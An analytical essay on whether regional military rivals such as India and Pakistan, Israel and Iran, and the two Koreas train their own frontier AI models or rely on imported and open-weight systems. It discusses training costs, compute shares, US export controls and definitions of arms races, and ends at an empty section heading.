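# Whether regional rivals race for frontier AI or rely on imported and open-weight systems

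## Frontier models, open weights and regional rivals: the background

Firms in the United States and China train almost all of the world's most capable AI models, but most of the states that prepare for war with a neighbour are other countries. A defence ministry in Delhi, Islamabad, Seoul or Tehran that wants AI can get it in four ways. It can train its own model, download a published model and run it on its own machines, rent access to a model that stays on a foreign company's servers, or buy a weapon with the AI already inside.

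Training costs far more than the other routes, and a state that trains its own model usually still imports the chips. Downloading a model is cheap and nobody can take the file back, but the ministry gets only what the developer chose to publish and needs staff who can make it useful. A rented model may be the best in the world, but the supplier or its government can cut off access overnight. A finished weapon requires the least work from the buyer but also gives it the least control over the software. In practice, militaries mix these routes. According to Associated Press reporting in SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* pages, Israel's forces used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked the results against Israel's in-house targeting systems.

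How regional rivals choose to obtain AI, and what they lose by not training the most advanced models themselves, determine whether their competition is part of the race for frontier AI or a traditional military rivalry between neighbours.

### Training, weights, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one small processing unit in the model influences another. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, divides this work into stages. Pre-training, the most compute-intensive stage, runs through billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular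 uses, with much less computing power but much more human labour.

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce an output from an input, such as a question or an image. Compute means the chips and data centres that both training and inference need. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but each use of it costs very little, so a state can hope to use AI that it could never have made.

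A ministry that skips training still needs compute, and needs more as its ambitions grow. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer, use more compute on each question than earlier models did. In *The Great AI Game* (2026), a study by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) and Austria's defence ministry, the institute's Johannes Späth cites a forecast that inference will overtake training in demand for data-centre capacity by 2030. Inference made up about a quarter of that demand in 2025.

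Post-training also lets such a ministry take a model that someone else paid to pre-train and teach it local languages, military vocabulary or what a rival's vehicles look like. A related technique, distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so that the student gains much of the teacher's skill without repeating the original work. Fast followers, developers that reproduce leading results some months late and at a fraction of the cost, rely heavily on distillation.

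### A frontier that moves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far models that anyone can download trail closed ones. It takes each model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. When the Chinese firm Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model, and the same would happen to a national model that a regional power finished and then did not update.

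Lawmakers prefer a fixed threshold, such as the one in a 2025 California statute, which counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, applied that threshold to published estimates and found that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fall short. Späth, who judges by benchmark performance, counts a Mistral model among the handful at the top, the only one that is neither American nor Chinese. Two or three countries are therefore at the frontier, depending on the test. By Späth's measure, no firm from India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran or either Korea is among them.

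Open-weight models trail the frontier. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes them from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A defence ministry can run such a model on its own computers indefinitely, but it cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what data it was trained on.

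How far behind these models are depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's running collection of measurements, put the average lag at four months in May 2026. The figure for cyber skills in October was six to seven months. All such figures compare only public models, and as Raschka points out, the leading firms may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Sovereign AI is the usual name for a government's attempt to control some of the chips, models or data its country's AI depends on. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) defines it more loosely, as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. Neither definition requires a frontier model or independence. Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for the United States and China, because the supply chains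 run through too many countries. Japan's Noetra project, a national effort to build models for robots and factories, plans to train them on about 27,500 chips from the American firm Nvidia.

### The model in the data centre and the software in the drone

People use the word AI for two quite different things that armies buy, and much confusion about regional competition starts there.

A large language model is a general-purpose system trained on a very wide range of material. The same weights can summarise an intercepted message, write software, translate Farsi or draft a plan. These models are also very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, as scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* At one byte per weight, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so running the model requires a rack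 of data-centre hardware.

The software that steers a drone onto a tank in its last few hundred metres only has to find certain kinds of object in a camera image and track them. The underlying method is similar to that of a frontier model. The first layers of an image-recognition network learn to pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into wheels, turrets or whole vehicles. But the network needs no knowledge of law, chemistry or Farsi. Detectors built for small on-board processors typically have millions of weights rather than trillions, and a modest team with the right pictures can train one on a modest budget. Späth describes Ukrainian drones that carry both camera and processor, lock onto a target that may be moving, and complete the attack after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Ukraine has no frontier developer, but it has more than 200 companies involved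 in making AI-powered drones.

General-purpose models have also been used in war. According to Späth, in February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which ran on Anthropic's Claude and data software from Palantir, helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours.

Evidence about one kind of system therefore proves little about the other. A successful drone campaign does not show that frontier models are unnecessary, since the drones did not use one, and the very high price of a frontier model does not show that poorer states cannot field effective AI weapons. The boundary between the two kinds may also shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already lists robotics and navigation models as general-purpose, and if drones come to rely on large versions of these, military AI that is now cheap will become more expensive.

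### Regional rivals and the hard cases

Regional rivals are two states that plan for war with each other and whose rivalry stays mainly within one region. The clearest examples are India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and the two Koreas. All six states depend on others for frontier models, but not all are weak in AI. In 2024, an index of 83 countries that Chatham House uses ranked South Korea sixth, Israel ninth and India tenth. South Korea's science ministry, using Epoch AI's list, counts eight notable South Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. South Korea has a real AI industry, but its models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

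India fits the definition in its rivalry with Pakistan but fits badly in its rivalry with China, which trains the kind of frontier models that India has to import. Japan is in the same position with China. By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind it. An Indian or Japanese officer who wanted the strongest model that nobody can switch off would therefore have to get it from a company under Chinese jurisdiction. Open weights give neither India nor Pakistan much advantage over the other, because both can download the same model at the same time.

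Russia is hard to classify for a different reason. It is a great military power whose nuclear arsenal has global reach, so "regional" understates its position, yet Späth's group of leaders includes no Russian model. Russia is most useful here as a comparison, because its military strength has not given it a place at the AI frontier. How hard it has tried to get there can't be inferred from its absence from a list of top models.

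### One competition or two

Späth states most clearly the view that regional states are not in the frontier race at all. He sees "two fundamentally different competitions, running in parallel". In the first, Washington and Beijing compete for the best models, and the losses from coming second compound. In the other, all other states compete over the terms of their dependence and the skill to turn available AI into military and economic results. He argues that a state that has never trained a frontier model can still develop targeting, logistics and autonomous systems, because open-weight models keep narrowing the gap with the leaders. Chatham House likewise finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that wide deployment often matters as much as a slightly stronger model, or more, except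 in military uses where milliseconds decide the outcome.

Späth cautions that the rubber band is a pattern from the recent past, not a law. If leading firms found a way to stop distillation, states that had built their plans on open models would be stranded.

The opposing view is that dependence is itself dangerous. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that a country relying on American or Chinese AI could remain formally sovereign while others control systems on which its defence, industry and health services run. An example came in June 2026, when a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for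 everybody until the government lifted the controls.

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the company's model shutdown drew a strong reaction there. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* mentions proposals for a $5 billion fund. In Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI*, one executive listed defence among the things that now run on models another government can withdraw. But Outlook Business counts Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran of the Tata group among those who would rather see India build applications. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) expects fear of overreliance and rising defence spending to challenge the assumption that AI is a two-way contest.

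The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Brookings concedes that no middle power can match the United States or China across the board, and it recommends open-weight models as a fallback when suppliers restrict access. The June shutdown disrupted rented models but left downloaded ones running, so it supports downloading models at least as strongly as training them. The camps still disagree about how long published models will stay close to the frontier, and how much a state should spend to protect itself in case they fall behind.

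South Korea is an example of this insurance. MLex reports that its officials say AI could become a strategic deterrent comparable to nuclear weapons, and the threat from North Korea adds to the urgency. The sovereign models being offered or adapted for military use are more modest, and clearly not frontier models. SK Telecom has signed an agreement with the defence ministry to adapt a Korean-built model. The plan, described in AMCHAM Korea's *Members’ News*, is to make a lightweight version, test it in the defence sector and then train it further on defence data. The internet company Naver offers the armed forces a model called SEED 4B for closed military networks, according to Herald Business' *Company unveils HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B model, outlines full-stack defense AI strategy* (2026). If "4B" has its usual meaning of four billion weights, the model is about one seven-hundredth the size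 of Kimi K3.

### Deterrence over AGI and stability between neighbours

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. AGI deterrence means threatening a state with sabotage, attack or other penalties to prevent it from seizing a decisive lead through AGI. Conventional stability means that neither of two rivals expects to gain by starting or widening a non-nuclear war.

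Regional rivals that only download, rent and buy AI have no AGI project for others to threaten to sabotage. Their AI matters mainly because it affects whether neighbours think they could win a war. If fear of dependence drove one of these rivals to seriously attempt frontier training, it could become a target of such threats, and its rival would have a new reason to strike early.

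## Who can pay for frontier training

How much a regional power would have to spend on its own frontier model depends on what it was trying to achieve. One training run yields one model, which competitors overtake within months. To stay at the frontier, a developer has to repeat the work every year on a larger scale. Staying a fixed time behind the leaders is far cheaper. Published estimates run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $500 billion, largely because they cover different aims.

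### One training run

The price of a run follows from the amount of arithmetic in it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, the one behind xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose the developer rents Nvidia chips that peak at about 10^15 operations a second, pays $2 an hour for each and gets 30 per cent of that speed. The run then takes about 470 million chip-hours and costs roughly $940 million. With 100,000 chips, it would last six and a half months. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume a rent of $1.50 to $3 and a utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) of 15 to 35 per cent. Across those ranges, the same run costs between $600 million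 and $2.8 billion. A billion dollars is a fair round figure for a run of that size, though newer models may well have needed more.

The final training run is the smaller part of the cost. When the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to disclose what they spent on computing for research. Denain and Wu compared those sums with the estimated cost of training the models each firm released, and with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

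| Developer and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Sum spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | about $480m |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | about $32m |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216m | 12.3% | about $27m |

The rest went on small-scale experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that the firms never released. MiniMax's higher share is uncertain because about 40 per cent of its training total is a rough estimate for one video model. Without that model family, the share falls to about 12 per cent. A ministry that budgeted only for the final run would need four to ten times as much, even before paying staff. For earlier models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI put research staff at 29 to 49 per cent of development costs.

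### A bill that grows every year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that frontier training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. An older Epoch estimate, covering the years from 2016, was 2.4-fold. Company accounts point to similar growth. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, about a third of global military spending.

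A state project would not need to match all of OpenAI's spending on compute. OpenAI serves about a billion people, and in 2025 it used roughly half of its compute to answer their queries. If the same split holds in 2026, the company will spend about $25 billion on research and training compute. That is a better estimate of what a government with few users would have to match, and the government would need several times as much the following year.

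### The cost of staying behind

Let C be the cost of the frontier today, g the factor by which that cost grows each year, and a the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed level of capability. A model that was at the frontier t years ago cost C/g^t when it was new. Since then, better methods have divided the compute it needs by a^t. Matching it today therefore costs

C / (g·a)^t

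Epoch's current figure for g is 3.5. Compute needs are commonly assumed to halve every eight months, which makes a about 2.8. The product is 9.8, so a developer one year behind pays about a tenth of the frontier price. A developer six months behind pays about a third, and one two years behind pays about one per cent. If C is $25 billion, that comes to $8 billion at six months, $2.5 billion at one year and $260 million at two years.

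The result is sensitive to both inputs. If compute needs halve only once a year, being a year behind costs 14 per cent of the frontier price, and using the older value for g gives 15 per cent. The formula leaves out the falling price of computation. Epoch finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year, and including this lowers the cost of being a year behind to about 7 per cent. The formula also omits salaries and makes no allowance for a developer that cannot buy chips at the market price.

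Real followers seem to do better than the formula predicts. MiniMax and Z.ai spent about 3 and 4 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, so the formula predicts that they would be roughly a year and a half behind. Yet by the usual measures the best open-weight models are only months behind, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed a Z.ai model as the leading open-weight system for cyber tasks. The comparison is loose, since Z.ai has probably raised its spending since 2025, but the formula plainly leaves out something that lowers the cost of following.

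Distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's outputs, lets a follower save on one of the most expensive parts of post-training, which is finding out what a good solution to a hard problem looks like. The leader had to pay experts to write solutions or let its model keep trying until it found one. The follower can collect the stronger model's outputs, often through the same paid interface that customers use, but it still has to pre-train a model or download one. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign.

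Followers also learn from published papers, rumours and close study of how a finished model behaves, according to Denain and Wu. Knowing that something can be done also saves a follower from spending on approaches that might have led nowhere. If followers do skip this exploration, a larger share of their research compute should go to final training runs than leaders' does. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. This evidence suggests that even followers spend most of their research compute on something other than the models they release.

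But staying a fixed time behind the frontier becomes more expensive as frontier costs rise. A tenth of the frontier price is $2.5 billion in 2026, but if costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, it will be about $9 billion in 2027 and $31 billion in 2028. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that followers can keep paying, arguing in *Import Imperatives* that revenue may go mostly to the developers at the very front and leave the others with rising costs and little income to cover them.

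### Set beside military budgets

The percentages below show three costs as a share of each regional rival's total military spending in 2025. The spending figures come from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that compiles data on military spending.

| State | Military spending, 2025 | One training run ($1bn) | A year of research compute, one year behind ($2.5bn) | A year of research compute at the frontier ($25bn) |
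|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $92.1bn | 1% | 3% | 27% |
| Saudi Arabia | $83.2bn (estimate) | 1% | 3% | 30% |
| Israel | $48.3bn | 2% | 5% | 52% |
| South Korea | $47.8bn | 2% | 5% | 52% |
| Pakistan | $11.9bn | 8% | 21% | 210% |
| Iran | $7.4bn | 14% | 34% | 338% |

These defence budgets are only a yardstick, because a government could also pay for AI from industrial policy funds or a sovereign wealth fund, and it has already committed most of its defence budget to soldiers and suppliers. Iran's figure is also too low, because Tehran pays for parts of its missile and drone programmes outside the official budget, often with oil money. SIPRI has no figure for North Korea.

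India, Saudi Arabia, Israel and South Korea could each pay for a single frontier training run with a very small fraction of their military spending. They could also afford to stay a year behind the frontier, at least for now. The claim that only the United States and China can afford the frontier is therefore false for a single run, but it is much closer to true for a permanent place there, since research compute alone would cost more than a quarter of what India spends on its military and about half of what Israel does. Rivals can also differ from each other in what they can afford, as a run that costs India one per cent of its military spending costs Pakistan eight per cent.

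### If hundreds of millions are enough

The low cost of following frontier developers can be used to argue that money does not decide who trains advanced models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax's total expenses, including salaries and the cost of serving customers, were $314 million for the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai's were $312 million for six months, and Anthropic's were about $9.7 billion for the year. Pakistan could fund a company the size of MiniMax for a year with less than 4 per cent of its military spending. If a near-frontier laboratory costs this little and so few countries have one, something other than money must be holding the rest back.

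The usual estimate is that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power, but another source's figures add up to about 82 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give the 90 per cent figure in *Sovereign by necessity?*. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, has figures for October 2025 that add up to the same total: nearly three-quarters for American firms and 15 per cent for China. The lower total comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

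Most of the difference comes from the figure for China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11 per cent measured by electrical power, but only about 5 per cent measured by chip performance, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, and its estimates of who owns the world's chips exclude these chips. The American share varies less, although counts by location and by ownership measure different things. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located. Ninety per cent is therefore at the top of the plausible range, and about 80 per cent is the better figure for where the chips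 are.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of power. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI capacity at that point at about 30 gigawatts, so OpenAI alone was using about 6 per cent of the total, slightly more than all of Europe had.

Even a rich buyer cannot quickly increase the supply of chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build, because new factories take years. China has the engineers and the money, and the OECD.AI post puts its companies' investment commitments at nearly $100 billion in a single year. No regional rival has a better substitute for American chips than Huawei's, yet Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

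Electricity looks like a smaller obstacle. Europe 2031 counts announced data-centre projects of at least a gigawatt each, totalling 5 gigawatts in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. Some of these will never open, and each gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front. A data centre may also do nothing for the host country's own models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a data centre in Gujarat or near Riyadh could just as well run their models.

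The cost of engineers depends on where a project recruits them. The Chinese company Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. Leicht estimates $65 billion over four years for a laboratory that would have to lure researchers away from American companies, which is more than a hundred times as much per year. A country that already has people who have trained large models can hope for a cost closer to Z.ai's. Other countries will struggle to hire such people at any price, because most of them work for the companies those countries are trying to catch.

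### Catching up alone, or together

Leicht argues against trying partly because of these inputs and partly because of timing. The data centres that produced today's American lead are tiny compared with those now opening, which companies decided to build years ago. The most ambitious plans elsewhere would match the capacity America had last year. He does not expect a new technique to help latecomers catch up, because the search for one also benefits from scale and the big laboratories have adopted new approaches several times without losing their lead. He worries most about a project that fails slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion will be tempted to wait another year, and then to push its ministries and companies into using an inferior product.

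After Washington's export directive cut off access to two American models in June 2026, *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) set out what a serious attempt at frontier training would take. It proposes a joint laboratory, run by a coalition of democracies, that would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half, $275–300 billion, would buy about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. Another $80 billion would go on electricity subsidies and payments to the regions that host the data centres, to maintain political support. The rest would pay for staff, acquisitions of existing AI companies, stronger power grids and rented compute while the data centres are being built.

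Leicht calls these figures informed guesses and says he is no expert on data centres. The largest is fairly plausible. The hardware would cost $190–230 billion at Epoch's figure of $38 billion a gigawatt, and Leicht deliberately adds a premium for inexperience and for entering a market where others have already reserved the supply. He expects a frontier model about two years after launch if things go well. But he expects none of this to happen, because cautious governments would have to risk their finances on a technical bet.

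No regional rival could afford the $125 billion a year alone, which is more than India's entire military budget. Leicht names the European Union, Canada and Australia as the likely founders of a joint effort. South Korea would also be invited, but he doubts it would reliably join because it depends so heavily on American security guarantees.

The OECD.AI post is far more optimistic about pooling. It argues that training costs the same however many countries use the model, so they could share the cost and then each run the finished model on their own machines with their own data. The post cites CERN and Airbus as precedents, and also points to five European "gigafactories" planned by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. It puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, about a thousandth of Leicht's total. The two estimates hardly conflict, because the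 post's figure covers one model and Leicht's covers a laboratory that keeps producing them.

The post's evidence on talent is weaker than it looks. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but that total includes people who grew up elsewhere and now work in California. The planned hardware is also modest. Five gigafactories would hold more than half a million chips, while OpenAI was already using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Newer chips would narrow that gap, but OpenAI is buying them too.

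Pooling resources for frontier training helps regional rivals least. India and Pakistan will not share a training cluster, and neither will Israel and Iran. Any of these countries could in principle join a coalition of countries outside its rivalry, but the other members would then have some say over a model it wanted for war.

### Permission

Leicht says the hard part of his project is buying the chips without American interference. Nvidia designs most of them, the US government can legally block their export, and Nvidia has enough American buyers that it would not lose much. He proposes that Europe threaten in return to withhold the lithography machines that chip factories require, but a lone regional power has no comparable threat to make.

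Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that sorted countries into tiers. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, eighteen close allies got preferential access, embargoed countries got almost none, and all others faced caps on the computing power they could import. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May, before its main obligations took effect.

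A Chinese company could get around such controls by renting chips in a data centre in another country, which American rules generally permitted, according to Epoch AI. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in a country under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China is the main target, but Iran and North Korea are under embargo too. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits on shipping chips.

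The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries that are not under embargo: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. American officials fear that the chips will be re-exported from there to China. India and South Korea are not among the five. A Malaysian company that can afford the chips now needs US approval to buy them, while an American-owned data centre in Malaysia may qualify for an exemption.

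## Whether regional rivals are racing each other

Money and American export rules limit what a regional power can build, but they do not explain its reasons for building AI. If India trains a model because Pakistan is training one, the two countries are racing, however far both trail OpenAI. If India instead wants a model that works in Tamil, or one that the US government cannot switch off, it would carry on even if Pakistan stopped.

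### What makes a race

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting aims or mutual fear. The increase can be in numbers or in quality. But a government may also arm to help an industry, to reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs the weapons whatever other states do. The United States Navy grew in the 1880s and 1890s with no apparent regard to any other power, and Huntington did not count that as a race. He also rejected the idea of a "general" arms race. When many states arm at once, he argued, either they are not reacting to each other or they are engaged in several separate two-state contests.

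In 1971, the strategist Colin Gray defined an arms race as a situation in which parties that see each other as adversaries rapidly increase or improve their arms and shape their forces based on what the other has done and may do next. He acknowledged at the start of the same article, excerpted in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, that it is extremely difficult to separate decisions aimed at a rival from decisions made for domestic reasons.

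Eleven years later, Gray was more sceptical. The United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other as its main enemy, watched the other's programmes obsessively and measured itself against them, but *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray 1982) argued that this alone did not make a race. Gray still thought the two were racing, with the Soviet Union moving faster, but Soviet planners kept to a five-year cycle and responded more to the overall level of American spending than to any particular American weapon. He found action and reaction mainly in total budgets and in the small tactical details of how to defeat a specific system. The same may hold for AI. A state that fears its neighbour's drones might raise its whole defence budget, or buy jammers, without starting an AI programme.

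Under these definitions, two states are racing only if they regard each other as likely opponents in a war, each reacts to what the other builds, and the reaction makes each build more, or faster, than it otherwise would. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what India would have built if Pakistan did not exist. The evidence is indirect: whether a programme speeds up after the rival's does, whether its design would match or defeat something the rival has, whether the government hides it from the rival, and what reason officials give for it.

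Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, objects to using the term "arms race" for AI at all. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he points out that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and that most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. He also applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 reserved the term for abnormal growth in military spending. Military budgets normally grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 per cent in a race. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the budget at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest between America and China an "adoption competition". He prefers to call it a security dilemma, in which the steps one state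 takes to protect itself leave others less safe.

Scharre is right that total AI spending is a poor measure of an arms race. Most of that money is commercial, and as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues, companies compete for revenue and market share, and carefully chosen statistics can support almost any story about who is winning. But Wallace's threshold would miss a real race in a small part of the military budget. If AI makes up 1 per cent of a country's military spending, it could double its AI spending in a year and raise the total by only 1 per cent. And an autonomous munition is a weapon, even if the technology inside it has other uses. It makes more sense to test for a race in models and a race in weapons separately than to ask whether there is a race in "AI".

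### Four patterns that resemble a race

Two neighbours can buy the same things at the same time without paying much attention to each other. When Southeast Asian air forces acquired supersonic fighters in the 1980s, observers worried about a regional race. Bernard Loo notes in RSIS's *Arms Races in Asia?* (2010) that most of the aircraft used early-1970s technology and replaced obsolete ones, and that the buyers did not acquire the refuelling planes they would have needed to fight far from home. In the 1990s, Western forces shrank and manufacturers were desperate for customers, so Asian governments bought modern equipment cheaply. Cheap published AI models create a similar buyers' market. The political scientist Barry Buzan, discussed in a book excerpted by Perlego, used the term "technological imperative" for the pressure on states to keep modernising as technology advances, even without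 an active rivalry. States that buy in parallel this way time their purchases to suppliers' releases rather than to their neighbours' programmes.

Competition for prestige is harder to separate from racing. Huntington counts the naval contest between Argentina and Chile from 1890 to 1902 as an arms race. *Rulers, Guns, and Money*, a history of the arms trade also excerpted by Perlego, describes it as a contest over which country was the most powerful republic in South America. Warships were the most visible things either could buy, and no vital interest was at stake. Both countries paid with foreign loans, so their creditors could press them to stop, and they settled peacefully. Rivals competing for prestige can therefore react to each other, but a government that mainly wants to look powerful will choose whatever looks most impressive. In AI that might be a national model that places well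 in an international ranking, and the chip supplier would have some of the leverage the creditors had.

Industrial and language policy give governments domestic reasons to build AI models. India's government-backed Sarvam 105B supports 22 Indian languages, which is far more useful for public services than for fighting Pakistan. But according to Gray's 1971 article, a state probably cannot ignore its opponent's build-up just because it believes the motives are domestic. A model that helps a farmer fill in a form in Urdu or Punjabi could also help an intelligence agency sort intercepted calls, so a programme that began as language policy in one country could still provoke a reaction in the other.

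The remaining possibility is that states want their own models as insurance against losing access to foreign ones. Huntington saw a similar motive in the decline of alliances, suggesting that states had come to prefer "owned" resources to "pledged" ones. A government that rents a foreign model relies on a pledge, and the American withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed how quickly a pledge can lapse. This insurance requires a model good enough to keep ministries and armed forces working if foreign access ends. That minimum may rise as the technology improves, but not merely because a neighbour has trained a new model.

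### What 67 governments are building

The best count of national programmes is CNAS's Sovereign AI Index, which covers projects announced since 2023 outside the United States and China. Each project must have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), which presents version 2.0 of the index, reports 184 projects in 67 countries by June 2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026, and 80 per cent of the new ones were data centres, chip clusters and similar infrastructure.

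Few of these governments are trying to build an independent AI industry. Forty per cent of the countries have only one project. Most of the model projects that disclose a base are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models. Three-fifths of those bases are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. CNAS estimates that about 40 per cent of all model projects train a model from scratch, a new high, and the number of these models has roughly doubled every year. But two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights, less than one-fortieth the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

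The 40 per cent figure is uncertain. The online version of the index, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, lists about 63 projects, of which 21, or a third, train a model from scratch. Another 25 disclose the model they started from, and the remaining 17 or so do not. Excluding the undisclosed projects would raise the from-scratch share to about 46 per cent. A separate survey by the market researcher Counterpoint, summarised in Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*, found that 56 per cent of national language models adapt an existing open one. Either way, a large minority of national model projects now include a complete training run, but very few of those runs approach frontier scale.

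Rivalry is a poor explanation for the surge as a whole. The newest entrants include Papua New Guinea, Paraguay and Uruguay, and Switzerland has trained a model from scratch. None of these countries is preparing to fight a neighbour. That so many governments started within three years looks more like a common response to a new technology than dozens of separate races, and Huntington considered the idea of such a "general" race a mistake. But a rival can still lead a government to expand a programme it started for other reasons. More than 80 per cent of disclosed investment is in the Middle East and East Asia, both regions with dangerous rivalries. This is weak evidence for a race because two rich countries, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, account for nearly two-thirds of the worldwide total, and CNAS's totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

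Pablo Chavez, who helped compile the index, found in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026) that 43 of the 50 model projects in the January data had either released their weights in some form or promised to. A government racing a neighbour would be unlikely to release models that the neighbour could download. But the index is built from public records, so it will miss secret military projects, which are the most likely to be part of a race.

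### Four pairs of neighbours

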